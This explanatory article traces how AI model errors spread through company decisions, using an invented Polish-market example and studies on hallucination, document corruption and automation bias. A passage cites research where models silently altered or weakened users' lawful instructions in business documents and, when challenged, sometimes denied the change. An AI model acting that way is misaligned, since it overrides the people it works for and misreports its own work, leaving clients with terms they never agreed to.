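# How AI errors spread through organizational decisions before anyone checks them

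## What does it mean for an AI error to spread through an organization?

Companies, public bodies and professional firms use AI models for early work such as ideas, background research, outlines and rough figures, and some of the output is wrong. An error spreads when somebody copies it into a document, a colleague builds on that document, and the people who later commit money or publish a plan rely on it without knowing where it came from. Everyone after the first step may work carefully, but nobody tested the starting point, and each new document makes the error harder to find.

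In an invented example, a Danish company that makes commercial dishwashers asks an AI model whether it should start selling in Poland. The model's two-page answer recommends entry and makes 20 factual claims about competitors, wages, hygiene rules and so on. Nineteen are right. The other gives the size of the Polish market as €480 million a year, when it is actually €180 million.

| Stage | What people add | What drops out | Who would have to act to catch the error |
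|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer | Nothing yet; the figure comes with a remark that estimates vary | Nothing yet | The analyst who asked, by looking the figure up in a trade report |
| Team memo | A recommendation to go ahead | The remark about estimates, and the fact that a model supplied the figure | The head of sales, by asking the analyst where the figure came from |
| Business case | An assumed market share of 5%, which turns €480 million into €24 million of yearly sales | The analyst's name; the source is now "internal analysis" | A finance manager, by tracing "internal analysis" back to the memo and its author |
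| Budget | €6 million for a warehouse and 15 new staff | The market size; only the sales target of €24 million remains | The budget committee, by reopening a business case that it has already accepted |
| Published strategy | A public promise of €24 million in Polish sales within three years | The 5% assumption and the rest of the calculation | A board member, by stopping a plan that the company has announced, or an outsider who knows the Polish market |

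With the true market size, the same 5% share would bring in €9 million. At the start, one person could have caught the error by looking up the market size. By the time of the budget, the wrong market size no longer appears anywhere. Only the €24 million remains, which is the wrong market size multiplied by a reasonable assumption about share, and nobody can look that figure up in a trade report.

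Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes a similar route: an analyst writes an assessment, an AI system summarizes it, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves it. In Hill's illustration, the analyst finds that "Option A performs best if demand remains above X", with moderate confidence and provided a certain supplier stays available. By the time the finding reaches the executive, it has become "analysis identifies Option A as optimal". The dishwasher company started from a false claim, but Hill argues that a decision can end up poorly supported even when every contribution is competent. Hill offers no data for this theory. Hill also grants that the mechanism is older than AI, which may mainly add more intermediate documents, produced faster and looking more finished. Organization theorists have long called one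 part of it uncertainty absorption, which means passing on a conclusion without the evidence and doubts behind it.

When a chatbot on a shop's website gives a customer the wrong deadline for a refund, the customer acts on the answer, loses the refund and has every reason to complain. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) groups such service chatbots with medical assistants and employers' knowledge tools, because users reasonably treat the information as coming from the organization. At the dishwasher company, by contrast, the chat answer harms nobody on the day. Perhaps two years later, it harms the 15 new employees, or a distributor that signed a lease because of the published strategy. None of them ever saw the chat, so their complaints would not lead back to it.

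In the memo, the €480 million became a *premise*, a claim that later work builds on without testing it again. It entered at the *idea stage*, the early phase of brainstorming, background research, outlines and first estimates, before anyone has committed money or made a decision. It then passed uncorrected through several *handoffs*, the points at which one person, team or firm passes work to the next. Along the way it lost its *provenance*, the record of where a claim came from, including whether a model produced it and who checked it. *Verification* means comparing a claim with a source or test independent of the model that produced it. A sales director who finds €480 million plausible has not verified it, and neither has an analyst who asks the same model whether it is sure. People often skip the comparison, partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid's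 output instead of seeking and weighing other information.

The true source of a claim can be lost before any human reads it. Some AI research tools divide the work among several agents, with one searching and taking notes and another assembling the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a note in which one of these agents put a $1 billion investment by the accounting firm PwC at roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The percentage does not appear in the source the agent cited. It came from a LinkedIn post and a PwC article, neither of which the agent listed. Any person or agent that received the note therefore got the figure with the wrong source.

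### Why a false sentence can read like a true one

A language model learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and answers a question by producing text that is likely to follow it. The same process produces true and false sentences, with the same grammar and level of detail. A *hallucination* is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no source, such as a claim about an invented study, event or court case.

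Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the first phase of training would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. Unlike spelling, a stranger's birthday follows no pattern that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they argue, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after that phase.

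Developers then train the model further, often to reduce such errors. But most of the tests they use to judge progress award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so models score better by guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different exact dates, all wrong, when an honest answer might have been "sometime in autumn".

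The size of the Polish market for commercial dishwashers is probably a fact of the same sort: few texts contain it, and a model can't work it out from anything else. A model that searches the web has a better chance, and hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. But Kalai and colleagues' analysis also covers models with search, which still face pressure to guess when the search turns up nothing useful.

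### Six kinds of error that can start the chain

A wrong market size is one possible beginning. The others need separate treatment because the check that catches one may do nothing for another.

An *invented fact* is the plainest case. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports on an audit of three commercial AI tools that write doctors' notes. Two of them produced notes of telephone calls that recorded a physical examination, which cannot happen by telephone. The next doctor to open the file would assume a colleague had examined the patient. Models invent sources too. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, describes one report that made a true statement about a $35 billion takeover but linked to a page that had never existed. In another report the link worked, but the page gave a different date from the report's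 for the end of a competition investigation. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats these as separate failures because a program can test whether a page exists, but somebody has to read it to see whether it supports the claim.

A *wrong number* often comes with a respectable source. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) describes how a model can cite the right dataset and still give the wrong figure, such as 6% for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 when the World Bank's figure is 5.7%. An agent may also supply a plausible number when the documents give none. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), a set of 70 test tasks, includes cases designed to elicit this error. A number can also mislead when it is unclear what it measures. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) criticizes an AI-written report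 on video-editing software that gives one product a market share of about 35% without explaining how the estimates were derived or whether the underlying reports define the market in the same way. The €480 million could have a similar problem. It might be the correct figure for all commercial kitchen equipment in Poland, in which case the analyst has to check what the number counts as well as find it in a source.

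An *unsupported causal claim* treats a real correlation as cause and effect and bases advice on it. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) wrote six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI, each describing a correlation without enough evidence to show causation. Four leading models received each scenario twice, once with a request for academic scrutiny and once with a request for practical advice. They held back from a causal conclusion in 92–100% of the academic trials but only 7–18% of the practical ones. A single follow-up asking them to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in 71–100% of cases, so the models could raise the objection but mostly didn't unless prompted. Six scenarios on one theme are narrow evidence, but the gap is very large, and it matters to a company deciding whether to enter Poland because that company will ask for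 practical advice.

The evidence that AI models make over-optimistic forecasts is weaker than it looks. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models how likely a plan was to succeed and, separately, how likely it was to fail. Its score amounts to adding the two answers and subtracting 100, and it calls a positive score optimism. Fourteen models scored positive. But a model that gives 60% to both success and failure scores +20, and the score doesn't show which answer is too high. The result does show that the models' probabilities don't add up to 100%, with an average discrepancy of 4 to 17 points. When a scenario stated the base rate (how often such things succeed in general), the models repeated it and the discrepancy vanished.

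Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*. They asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. However, the study tested forecasts for only one share, and a volatile one.

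*Silent damage to a document* can make a correct claim wrong. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 professional fields. Each model was asked to make an edit and then reverse it, such as splitting a set of accounts into files by type of expense and merging them again, so a perfect editor would return the original. After 20 edits, the three best models, all from early 2026, had lost 25% of the content on average, mostly through rare but severe errors. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models handled without loss. After only two edits, the same three models had lost 3–6%, which is probably closer to what happens to a memo that somebody asks a model to shorten and then reformat. Even so, a market size of €180 million that was correct in the chat could be wrong in the memo, and the analyst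 who checked it on the first day would have no reason to look again.

The remaining kind is the *missing alternative*, an option the answer should include but doesn't. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) put seven common business dilemmas to leading models. Whatever the company's circumstances, the models mostly favored the fashionable side, such as differentiation over commoditization and the long term over the short term. A cheap, standardized product may be the right choice for some of those companies, but their managers would have to think of it themselves.

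### What checking the sources would find

If the analyst at the dishwasher company had checked each of the 20 claims against a good source, they would have found no website or accounts for an invented competitor. They would also have corrected the €480 million to €180 million, provided they read what the figure covered. Source checks work on both errors because each is a written statement that can be compared with something outside the page.

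The same check could miss a bad causal claim. If the answer included the claim that entering Poland made Danish firms grow faster, the analyst would find the growth figures and tick them off, although firms that are already growing may be more likely to expand abroad. A forecast has no source to open, so the analyst can check only the assumptions and past cases behind it. Somebody has to compare the new version of a document with the old one to find damage from editing.

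Now suppose the model's answer compared opening a Polish subsidiary with staying out, but omitted a third option, selling through an established Polish distributor, which would have needed no warehouse. All 20 claims could be true and well sourced, so the analyst would find nothing false when checking them, and the company could still make the wrong decision.

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes a real case in which business users reviewed an AI's plan for raising sales. The AI had considered only levels of advertising and other spending that the company had tried before. Spending more than ever before is an obvious idea that requires no technical skill, but every participant missed the restriction. The researchers suggest that the choice may have been hard to spot in a paragraph of text, or that the users may have struggled to imagine an alternative.

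AI reviewers show the same weakness. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in lists of acceptable answers and had models review them. The models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as wrongly omitted ones. The researchers argue that a reviewer can challenge an item that is on the list, but has to write the list again to find a missing one.

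Fox and colleagues found much the same with 500 pairs of doctors' notes, each pair identical except for one error. They measured how often an AI checker gave the flawed note the lower score, where random guessing would achieve 0.5. Across eight designs, the checkers achieved 0.79–0.94 when the error added or altered something, and 0.50–0.63 when it removed something.

People may do better than this, at least in medicine. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. But a physician knows roughly what a consultation note should contain. The head of sales has no similar guide for a memo on Poland, which may be the first thing anyone in the company has written on the subject.

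## How often is AI output wrong at the idea stage, and how does that compare with people?

The dishwasher company example used an invented rate of one error in 20 claims. Real rates depend heavily on the task and on what researchers count as an error. Some leading models get about a fifth of hard factual questions wrong when answering from memory. When a researcher asked four leading models to help justify decisions that the data did not support, the models almost never explained why the data were too weak. People make many errors too. In medical journals, about one citation in six does not properly support its claim. Few studies have given people and current models the same early-stage task, so these figures cannot show which a company should trust more.

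### Guessing at facts

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, uses *AA-Omniscience v1.1* to test how well models recall facts in fields such as business, law and health, and how often they guess when they don't know. It calls the second measure the "hallucination rate". In late October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

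GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate is the number of questions it got wrong divided by the number it got wrong, answered only in part or declined to answer. The calculation leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the rate does not mean that it gets six questions in ten wrong. For example, if a model gets 70 questions out of 100 right, gets 18 wrong and declines the other 12, its hallucination rate is 18 out of 30, or 60%, although it got only 18% of all the questions wrong.

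Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With the published results for two models from October, simple arithmetic gives the approximate breakdown:

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or answered in part | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11% |

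Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon would put fewer false claims into a memo. An analyst who reads "€480 million" may not look for a trade report, as they would if the answer were "I don't know."

These rates are probably too high for everyday questions. The firm removed questions that models had come to answer easily, so the remaining ones are hard. An ordinary list of 20 claims about Poland would include many easier ones, such as its currency or largest cities. But the size of a niche market could be as hard as anything in the test.

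The test also measures recall, whereas many tools now search the web before answering. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) tested models on questions about facts newer than their training text. Models without search tools got 0–6% right, while single agents with search tools often reached 70–100% and averaged about 75%. Letting a model pass parts of the work to other agents generally didn't help. Accuracy fell in 22 of 32 comparisons and rose in seven. A company that switches on web search should expect far fewer errors about recent events, but it still needs to check the answers.

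### Completing a whole assignment

Most early work requires someone to decide what to look for, judge which findings matter and write them up. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Its researchers grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% in the first round for the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

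In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra's work met 65% of Epoch's requirements and Claude Fable 5.2's met 82%. Missing 35% of the requirements does not imply that 35% of the statements were false.

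The weaknesses Hong describes matter more at the idea stage than the averages do. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A model could accurately list Poland's hygiene rules, wages and competitors, and mention only in passing that one distributor already supplies most hotels. Someone who looked up each claim would find no errors. An experienced salesperson might notice the problem on reaching the point about the distributor, but would have to read past the material the model had put first.

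Epoch chose the tasks, set the standard and graded the work, and a research group's tasks may not resemble a manufacturer's. Employees also don't always meet the standard their employer expects. Epoch's result shows that the models fell short of good human work, but not how often a tired analyst on a tight deadline would fall short too.

Tests of financial work also suggest that a model can do much of an assignment well without producing something ready to use. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a set of 160 accounting tasks, Claude Fable 5 met about 56% of the grading criteria on average but passed only about 10% of the tasks on a single attempt. In a separate test of professional spreadsheet work, published alongside Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 38.3%. Test designers look for tasks that leave room for improvement, so these scores are little guide to how models handle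 easier accounting work. They are more relevant to a company that asks for a whole market model and assumes the rest is good because the first page is.

### Leaving out what went wrong

An analyst who can't open a file will normally tell the person waiting for the result. If a model can't open a file and its answer omits that fact, the answer can mislead people even when every number in it is right.

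Suppose the dishwasher company gives a model its sales records from five countries and asks it to estimate demand in Poland. The Czech file is damaged, so the model uses only the other four, and its answer doesn't disclose this. The analyst can trace every number in the answer to a real record. But Czechia may be the country most like Poland, and the head of sales will believe that the estimate includes Czech sales.

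Models that summarize other people's work can leave out doubts in the same way. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Su (2026) had eight models turn reports from subordinate agents into a final answer, using material based on peer review, appeal courts and parliamentary inquiries. The models adopted a planted procedural error in only 2.9% of rulings, but dropped limitations that witnesses had stated in up to 65% of the claims they cited. Although the 65% is the worst result and not an average, the contrast matches the pattern in the previous section, where AI reviewers noticed wrong additions much more readily than missing material. Reminding the models of their duties reduced these failures but did not eliminate them.

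A model may also change the task without telling anyone. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful requests for business documents, such as payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instructions without flagging the change in 43% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 30%. The pooled rate for the other 13 models was 5.8%. Some of the changes may have been sensible, since they were most common in areas such as law and personnel, where a cautious lawyer might suggest one. But a lawyer would normally raise the change with the client, who could refuse it. A client who isn't told may sign the document believing that it contains the agreed terms.

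### Advice built on weak data

The wording of the question may also have mattered in Okumura's experiment, where models' answers were cautious about causal claims when the question asked for academic scrutiny, but mostly not when it asked for practical advice. In five of the six scenarios, the practical question took a course of action for granted, such as by asking how to propose something at a management meeting. Only one of the 200 answers to these questions gave a specific reason to doubt the causal claim.

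The remaining scenario described a firm that had adopted generative AI and cut its report-writing time by 40%. Its practical question was "How should we judge this?", and 34 of 40 answers stayed cautious. A manager might therefore get a better answer to "How should we judge whether Poland is worth entering?" than to "Help me present the case for entering Poland." However, only one scenario used the open wording, it also differed from the others in content, and Okumura noticed the pattern after seeing the results. The advice is easy to follow, but someone would need to ask the models both questions about the same data to find out whether the wording caused the difference.

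An answer counted as cautious only if it named a particular problem, such as the possibility that firms with fewer meetings had adopted AI in order to reduce them. Recommending careful consideration wasn't enough. That seems the right test for a memo, because a colleague needs a specific problem to investigate. One of the four models also scored all the answers. Okumura scored 50 of them by hand and agreed with its scores in 90% of cases, but those 50 answers came from a single model, and every prompt was in Japanese.

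The one-in-200 figure covers only cases in which the models should have objected, so it would not apply to a company with good experimental data. Few companies have such data when they are still deciding what to investigate.

### Damage from repeated editing

Once a memo exists, people ask models to shorten it, reorganize it and turn it into slides. Laban and colleagues' DELEGATE-52 test measures how much of a document survives when models make edits and then reverse them. The three best models had an average loss of 25% after 20 edits, which is neither the share of words that changed nor the chance of an error.

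For each of the 52 fields, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that breaks a document into its meaningful parts and compares them with the original. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each make up 40% of the score, and tips make up 20%. Rewriting 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot. A loss of 25% means the score fell by 25 points on average. IT Brew, a trade publication, wrote that the models "corrupted data about one-quarter of the time", which is instead a claim about how often errors occur and would mislead anyone planning how often to check.

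The average also doesn't show how the damage occurs. The researchers counted a critical failure whenever one edit and its reversal together lowered the score by at least 10 points. These failures caused about 80% of the damage, which is why the researchers call the errors sparse but severe. Over 20 edits, at least one critical failure occurred in 38% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50% with Claude 4.6 Opus and 55% with GPT 5.4. Between failures, the models often returned a nearly perfect document, so a manager who finds no errors in the first three edits still knows little about the fourth.

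The better models also tended to fill in wrong content where weaker models left gaps. Someone checking a budget may notice a missing row more easily than a row with the wrong amount, which looks complete.

After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 had lost about 9% of a 1,000-token document (roughly 750 English words) but 40% of one ten times as long. The short memo about Poland would therefore be safer than the business case developed from it.

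Microsoft, which employs the researchers, later explained the limits of the work in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the experiment as a deliberate stress test with little human checking between steps, and says it does not measure task success, users' outcomes or a model's overall ability. Microsoft adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialized tools, which is plausible, but the note gives no figures for this. In the original experiment, four models did worse by an average of six points when given simple tools for handling files and running code, although Microsoft cautions that this basic setup does not represent commercial products.

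Newer models probably lose less content. Among OpenAI's models in the test, the share of content that survived 20 edits rose from 15% for GPT 4o to 72% for GPT 5.4 over 16 months. The 25% loss therefore describes the best models of early 2026, and later models would need their own tests.

### How often people get it wrong

Spreadsheets offer the best-known record of human error in office work. In *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009) audited 50 spreadsheets that organizations were using and found errors in 94% of them, but in only about 1–2% of the cells containing formulas. The same audit can therefore make people look careless or careful, depending on whether errors are counted by spreadsheet or by cell. In a companion study, the same researchers found that many errors had no effect on the results, while a few had a large one.

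People also misreport sources. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, combined 46 studies that had compared claims in medical articles with the works they cited. About 17% of the citations were inaccurate, and about 8% had serious errors, such as a source that did not support the claim at all. Specialists wrote these articles for publication, usually with reviewers and editors to check their work. An analyst's first memo gets less attention, so there is no reason to assume it would be more accurate.

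One human error became part of a debate about national budgets. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of national income had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the paper in arguing for spending cuts. In *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013), Herndon, Ash and Pollin found that a formula in the original spreadsheet had left out five of the 20 countries. They calculated a corrected average of 2.2% growth a year.

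The spreadsheet mistake explained only about 0.3 points of the difference. Most of it came from missing data and from how the economists averaged the countries, which they defended. The case is still similar in most ways to what happened at the dishwasher company. A number appeared in a respectable document, other people built arguments on it, and for three years hardly anyone could see the calculation.

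The 17% for medical citations and the 22% for Claude Fable 5.1 come from different tasks, so they don't show that people and the model are wrong about equally often. The medical authors had their sources in front of them and chose what to cite, while the model answered hard questions from memory. A fair comparison would give both the same assignment, time and access to sources.

A few studies come closer to comparing AI with people at the idea stage. CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?* describes an experiment in which three older models decided how much stock to order before knowing the demand. People in this situation tend to order too little when profit margins are high and too much when they are low. The models made the same mistakes, often to a greater degree. GPT-4 would calculate the best quantity correctly and then reason its way to a different one.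 These models are several generations old, so their results are weak evidence about the models of 2026. The more recent study of Nvidia forecasts, in which managers did worse after consulting ChatGPT than after talking to peers, covered only one company's shares. Neither study is a good basis for claiming that people are generally more accurate than AI, and the citation and spreadsheet studies don't support the opposite claim.

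### Is this just an old problem?

Organizations have always built plans on numbers that nobody checked, so AI did not create the problem. The debt study shows that experts can make this mistake in public without any help from a model. A company that blames the model for every bad premise will miss the ones its own staff supply. Still, there are several ways AI might make the problem larger or harder to fix.

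The simplest is *volume*. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 factual claims a year and got 2% wrong, which makes 20 errors. With AI it gets 1% wrong but writes 5,000 claims, which makes 50 errors. The team is worse off unless it also checks more. These numbers are invented because the tests above measure errors per question, task or document. Somebody would have to count the unchecked claims in an organization's documents before and after it adopted AI to settle the matter.

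AI may also change how polished early estimates look. A person's estimate often looks rough, with a range in the margin or an apology in the covering email, while a model's guess looks as finished as its facts. The guessing tests capture part of this by measuring how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. They do not measure whether readers check a polished answer less often than a rough one, which matters more for how errors spread.

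There is better evidence that different models make the same errors. In four of Okumura's scenarios, none of the 160 practical answers contained a specific causal objection, although they came from four models made by three companies. Romasanta and colleagues also found that leading models favored the same fashionable strategies. Two competitors could consult different models, receive the same unsupported advice and each take the other's plan as confirmation. Shared errors also make one model less useful for checking another. People share errors too, as the debt study shows, but that study's readers could at least see that they were all citing the same two economists.

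The last difference is that *nobody remembers writing the claim*. An analyst who guessed the size of the Polish market would probably remember guessing, and a colleague could ask. Herndon and colleagues found the missing countries because Reinhart and Rogoff still had their spreadsheet and shared it. A model can also answer questions about its work, with mixed results. When AlShikh challenged Claude over 65 silent changes to instructions, Claude admitted in 75% of cases that it had substituted its own judgment. In another 20%, it deflected, denied the change or kept its added caveats. The original request and the altered document were both available during those challenges, but the finance manager at the dishwasher company has only a business case that cites "internal analysis".

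## Why do people accept an AI answer without checking it?

People accept AI answers mostly because checking takes time and attention and the answers are usually right. Psychologists studied the same behavior in users of cockpit automation long before chatbots existed. In a recent experiment, people who asked an AI assistant for help with logic puzzles followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. But people also ignore good advice. Checking every claim would often take more effort than it saved.

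### Following a faulty cockpit aid

By the 1990s, airlines and regulators had automated much of the work of flying, partly to reduce human error. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two kinds of mistake that these systems made possible. An *error of omission* means missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. An *error of commission* means acting on wrong advice from the aid. The analyst at the dishwasher company commits an error of commission by copying €480 million into the memo. Failing to consider a Polish distributor because the model's answer didn't include one is closer to an error of omission.

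In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and whether they follow its wrong instructions. They had 80 students use a simple flight simulator, steering with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. Half the students also had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but that the map and gauges never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

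| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, which students without it hardly ever missed. They also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, even though the correct readings were on the same screen. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the gap between the two groups should set off "alarm bells" about modern cockpit design. But the students with the aid also did better overall, because it was right so often. An AI model could similarly improve most of a company's memos while making people worse at catching the few errors that matter.

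On average, the students underestimated the aid, so too much faith in it doesn't explain the result. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds, though the correlation doesn't establish whether the feeling or the errors came first.

In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that people fail to check automated systems partly because their attention is limited, and not only because they are lazy. People watch a system least closely when other tasks compete for their attention, as steering did in the simulator. Experts do this too, and practice alone doesn't prevent it. In some experiments, people looked at the correct reading and still followed the wrong advice, apparently without taking in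 what they had seen.

If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, telling staff to be more careful will achieve little. An analyst who opens the trade report while answering emails could see €180 million there and still leave €480 million in the memo.

### Does the same thing happen with AI models?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. According to the report, the strength and persistence of this bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result.

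Bengio and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data using suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favorably. An office tool that lets an analyst accept a figure with one click, but requires a search elsewhere to correct it, would probably let more errors through. Bengio and colleagues give no comparable figures for the effect of accountability.

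In one clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumors on their own after several months of working with AI. If something similar happens in offices, the people who check a model's work could gradually lose the skill they need to do it. However, the finding may not apply there, because spotting a tumor in an image is very different from judging a market estimate.

Unlike a cockpit warning, a chatbot's answer usually comes with a fluent explanation, which gives the reader something else to judge it by. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues, and well-written wrong answers passed as credible. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, so it is hard to tell which change, if either,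 caused the shift. They also didn't compare polished answers with rough ones.

### Wrong answers to logic puzzles

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured how often people follow a wrong answer when they could work out the right one, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

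In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven such puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the others could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants with access consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

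People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People with an AI assistant solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it. They also rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning about the problem. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person delegates one step but still directs the reasoning. The 80% figure overstates how often the assistant changed people's minds, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Someone who had already thought of 10 cents would count as following it. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the damage.

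Two more experiments brought the total to 1,372 people. One added time pressure, and the other added payment for correct answers and immediate feedback. Neither eliminated the effect. People who trusted AI more followed more of the wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer.

The analyst in the Polish case would have less to go on than the people solving these puzzles. Anyone who adds up the prices of the bat and ball can see that 10 cents is wrong, but the analyst can't work out the size of the Polish dishwasher market just by thinking about it.

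### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

In their experiment, Parra-Moyano and colleagues first showed the managers and executives a recent chart of Nvidia's share price, which had risen steeply. Everyone privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the forecast in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone submitted a revised forecast.

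The two groups started with similar expectations. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the ChatGPT group then raised its forecasts by an average of $5.11, while the discussion group lowered its forecasts by $2.20. By the end of the month, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts had proved less accurate than its original ones, and the discussion group's had proved more accurate.

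The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, while the discussion group became less likely to. The researchers treated the decimals as a sign of overconfidence. They might be, but an executive who copied a number from ChatGPT would also give decimals. Shaw and Nave's result is stronger evidence about confidence because they asked people directly how confident they were.

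The finding about optimism is fairly solid because participants were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT. The finding about accuracy depends on how Nvidia's share price moved in a single month. The price evidently ended up below most of the forecasts, so people who had raised their forecasts looked less accurate than people who had lowered them. If the price had soared that month, the same revisions could have made ChatGPT look like the better adviser. The study also had no group that reconsidered their forecasts without advice, so we don't know how much people would have revised on their own.

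The executives may have passed on an optimistic bias that was already in ChatGPT's advice. In research presented by Clifton Green and summarized by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), language models forecast share returns of about 2% a month on average, but the actual return in the following month averaged 1.12%. Pointing the models to research on reducing optimism in people's forecasts made little difference.

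The version of ChatGPT in the Nvidia experiment had no live market data, so a current model with web search might give different advice. Çelebi lists several possible reasons for the executives' response, including that detailed, confident answers impressed them and that they felt no social pressure to avoid looking naive. The experiment didn't test these reasons separately, but it does show that people will change a forecast they have already written down. An analyst who starts with the model's number has no earlier forecast to return to, and may also be subject to anchoring, in which the first figure someone sees influences their later judgments.

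### When consultants questioned the model

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, consultants with access to the model completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster than those without it. Graders also rated the quality of their work more than 40% higher.

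The researchers also designed a task to mislead the model. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. About 84% of consultants working without AI got it right, compared with 60–70% of those using GPT-4, an average drop of 19 percentage points.

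That drop doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants, because the researchers chose a task they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a leading model of 2026 might well account for the details in the interview notes. The more lasting finding is that the same people can do better work with a model on one task and worse work on the next, without recognizing the difference.

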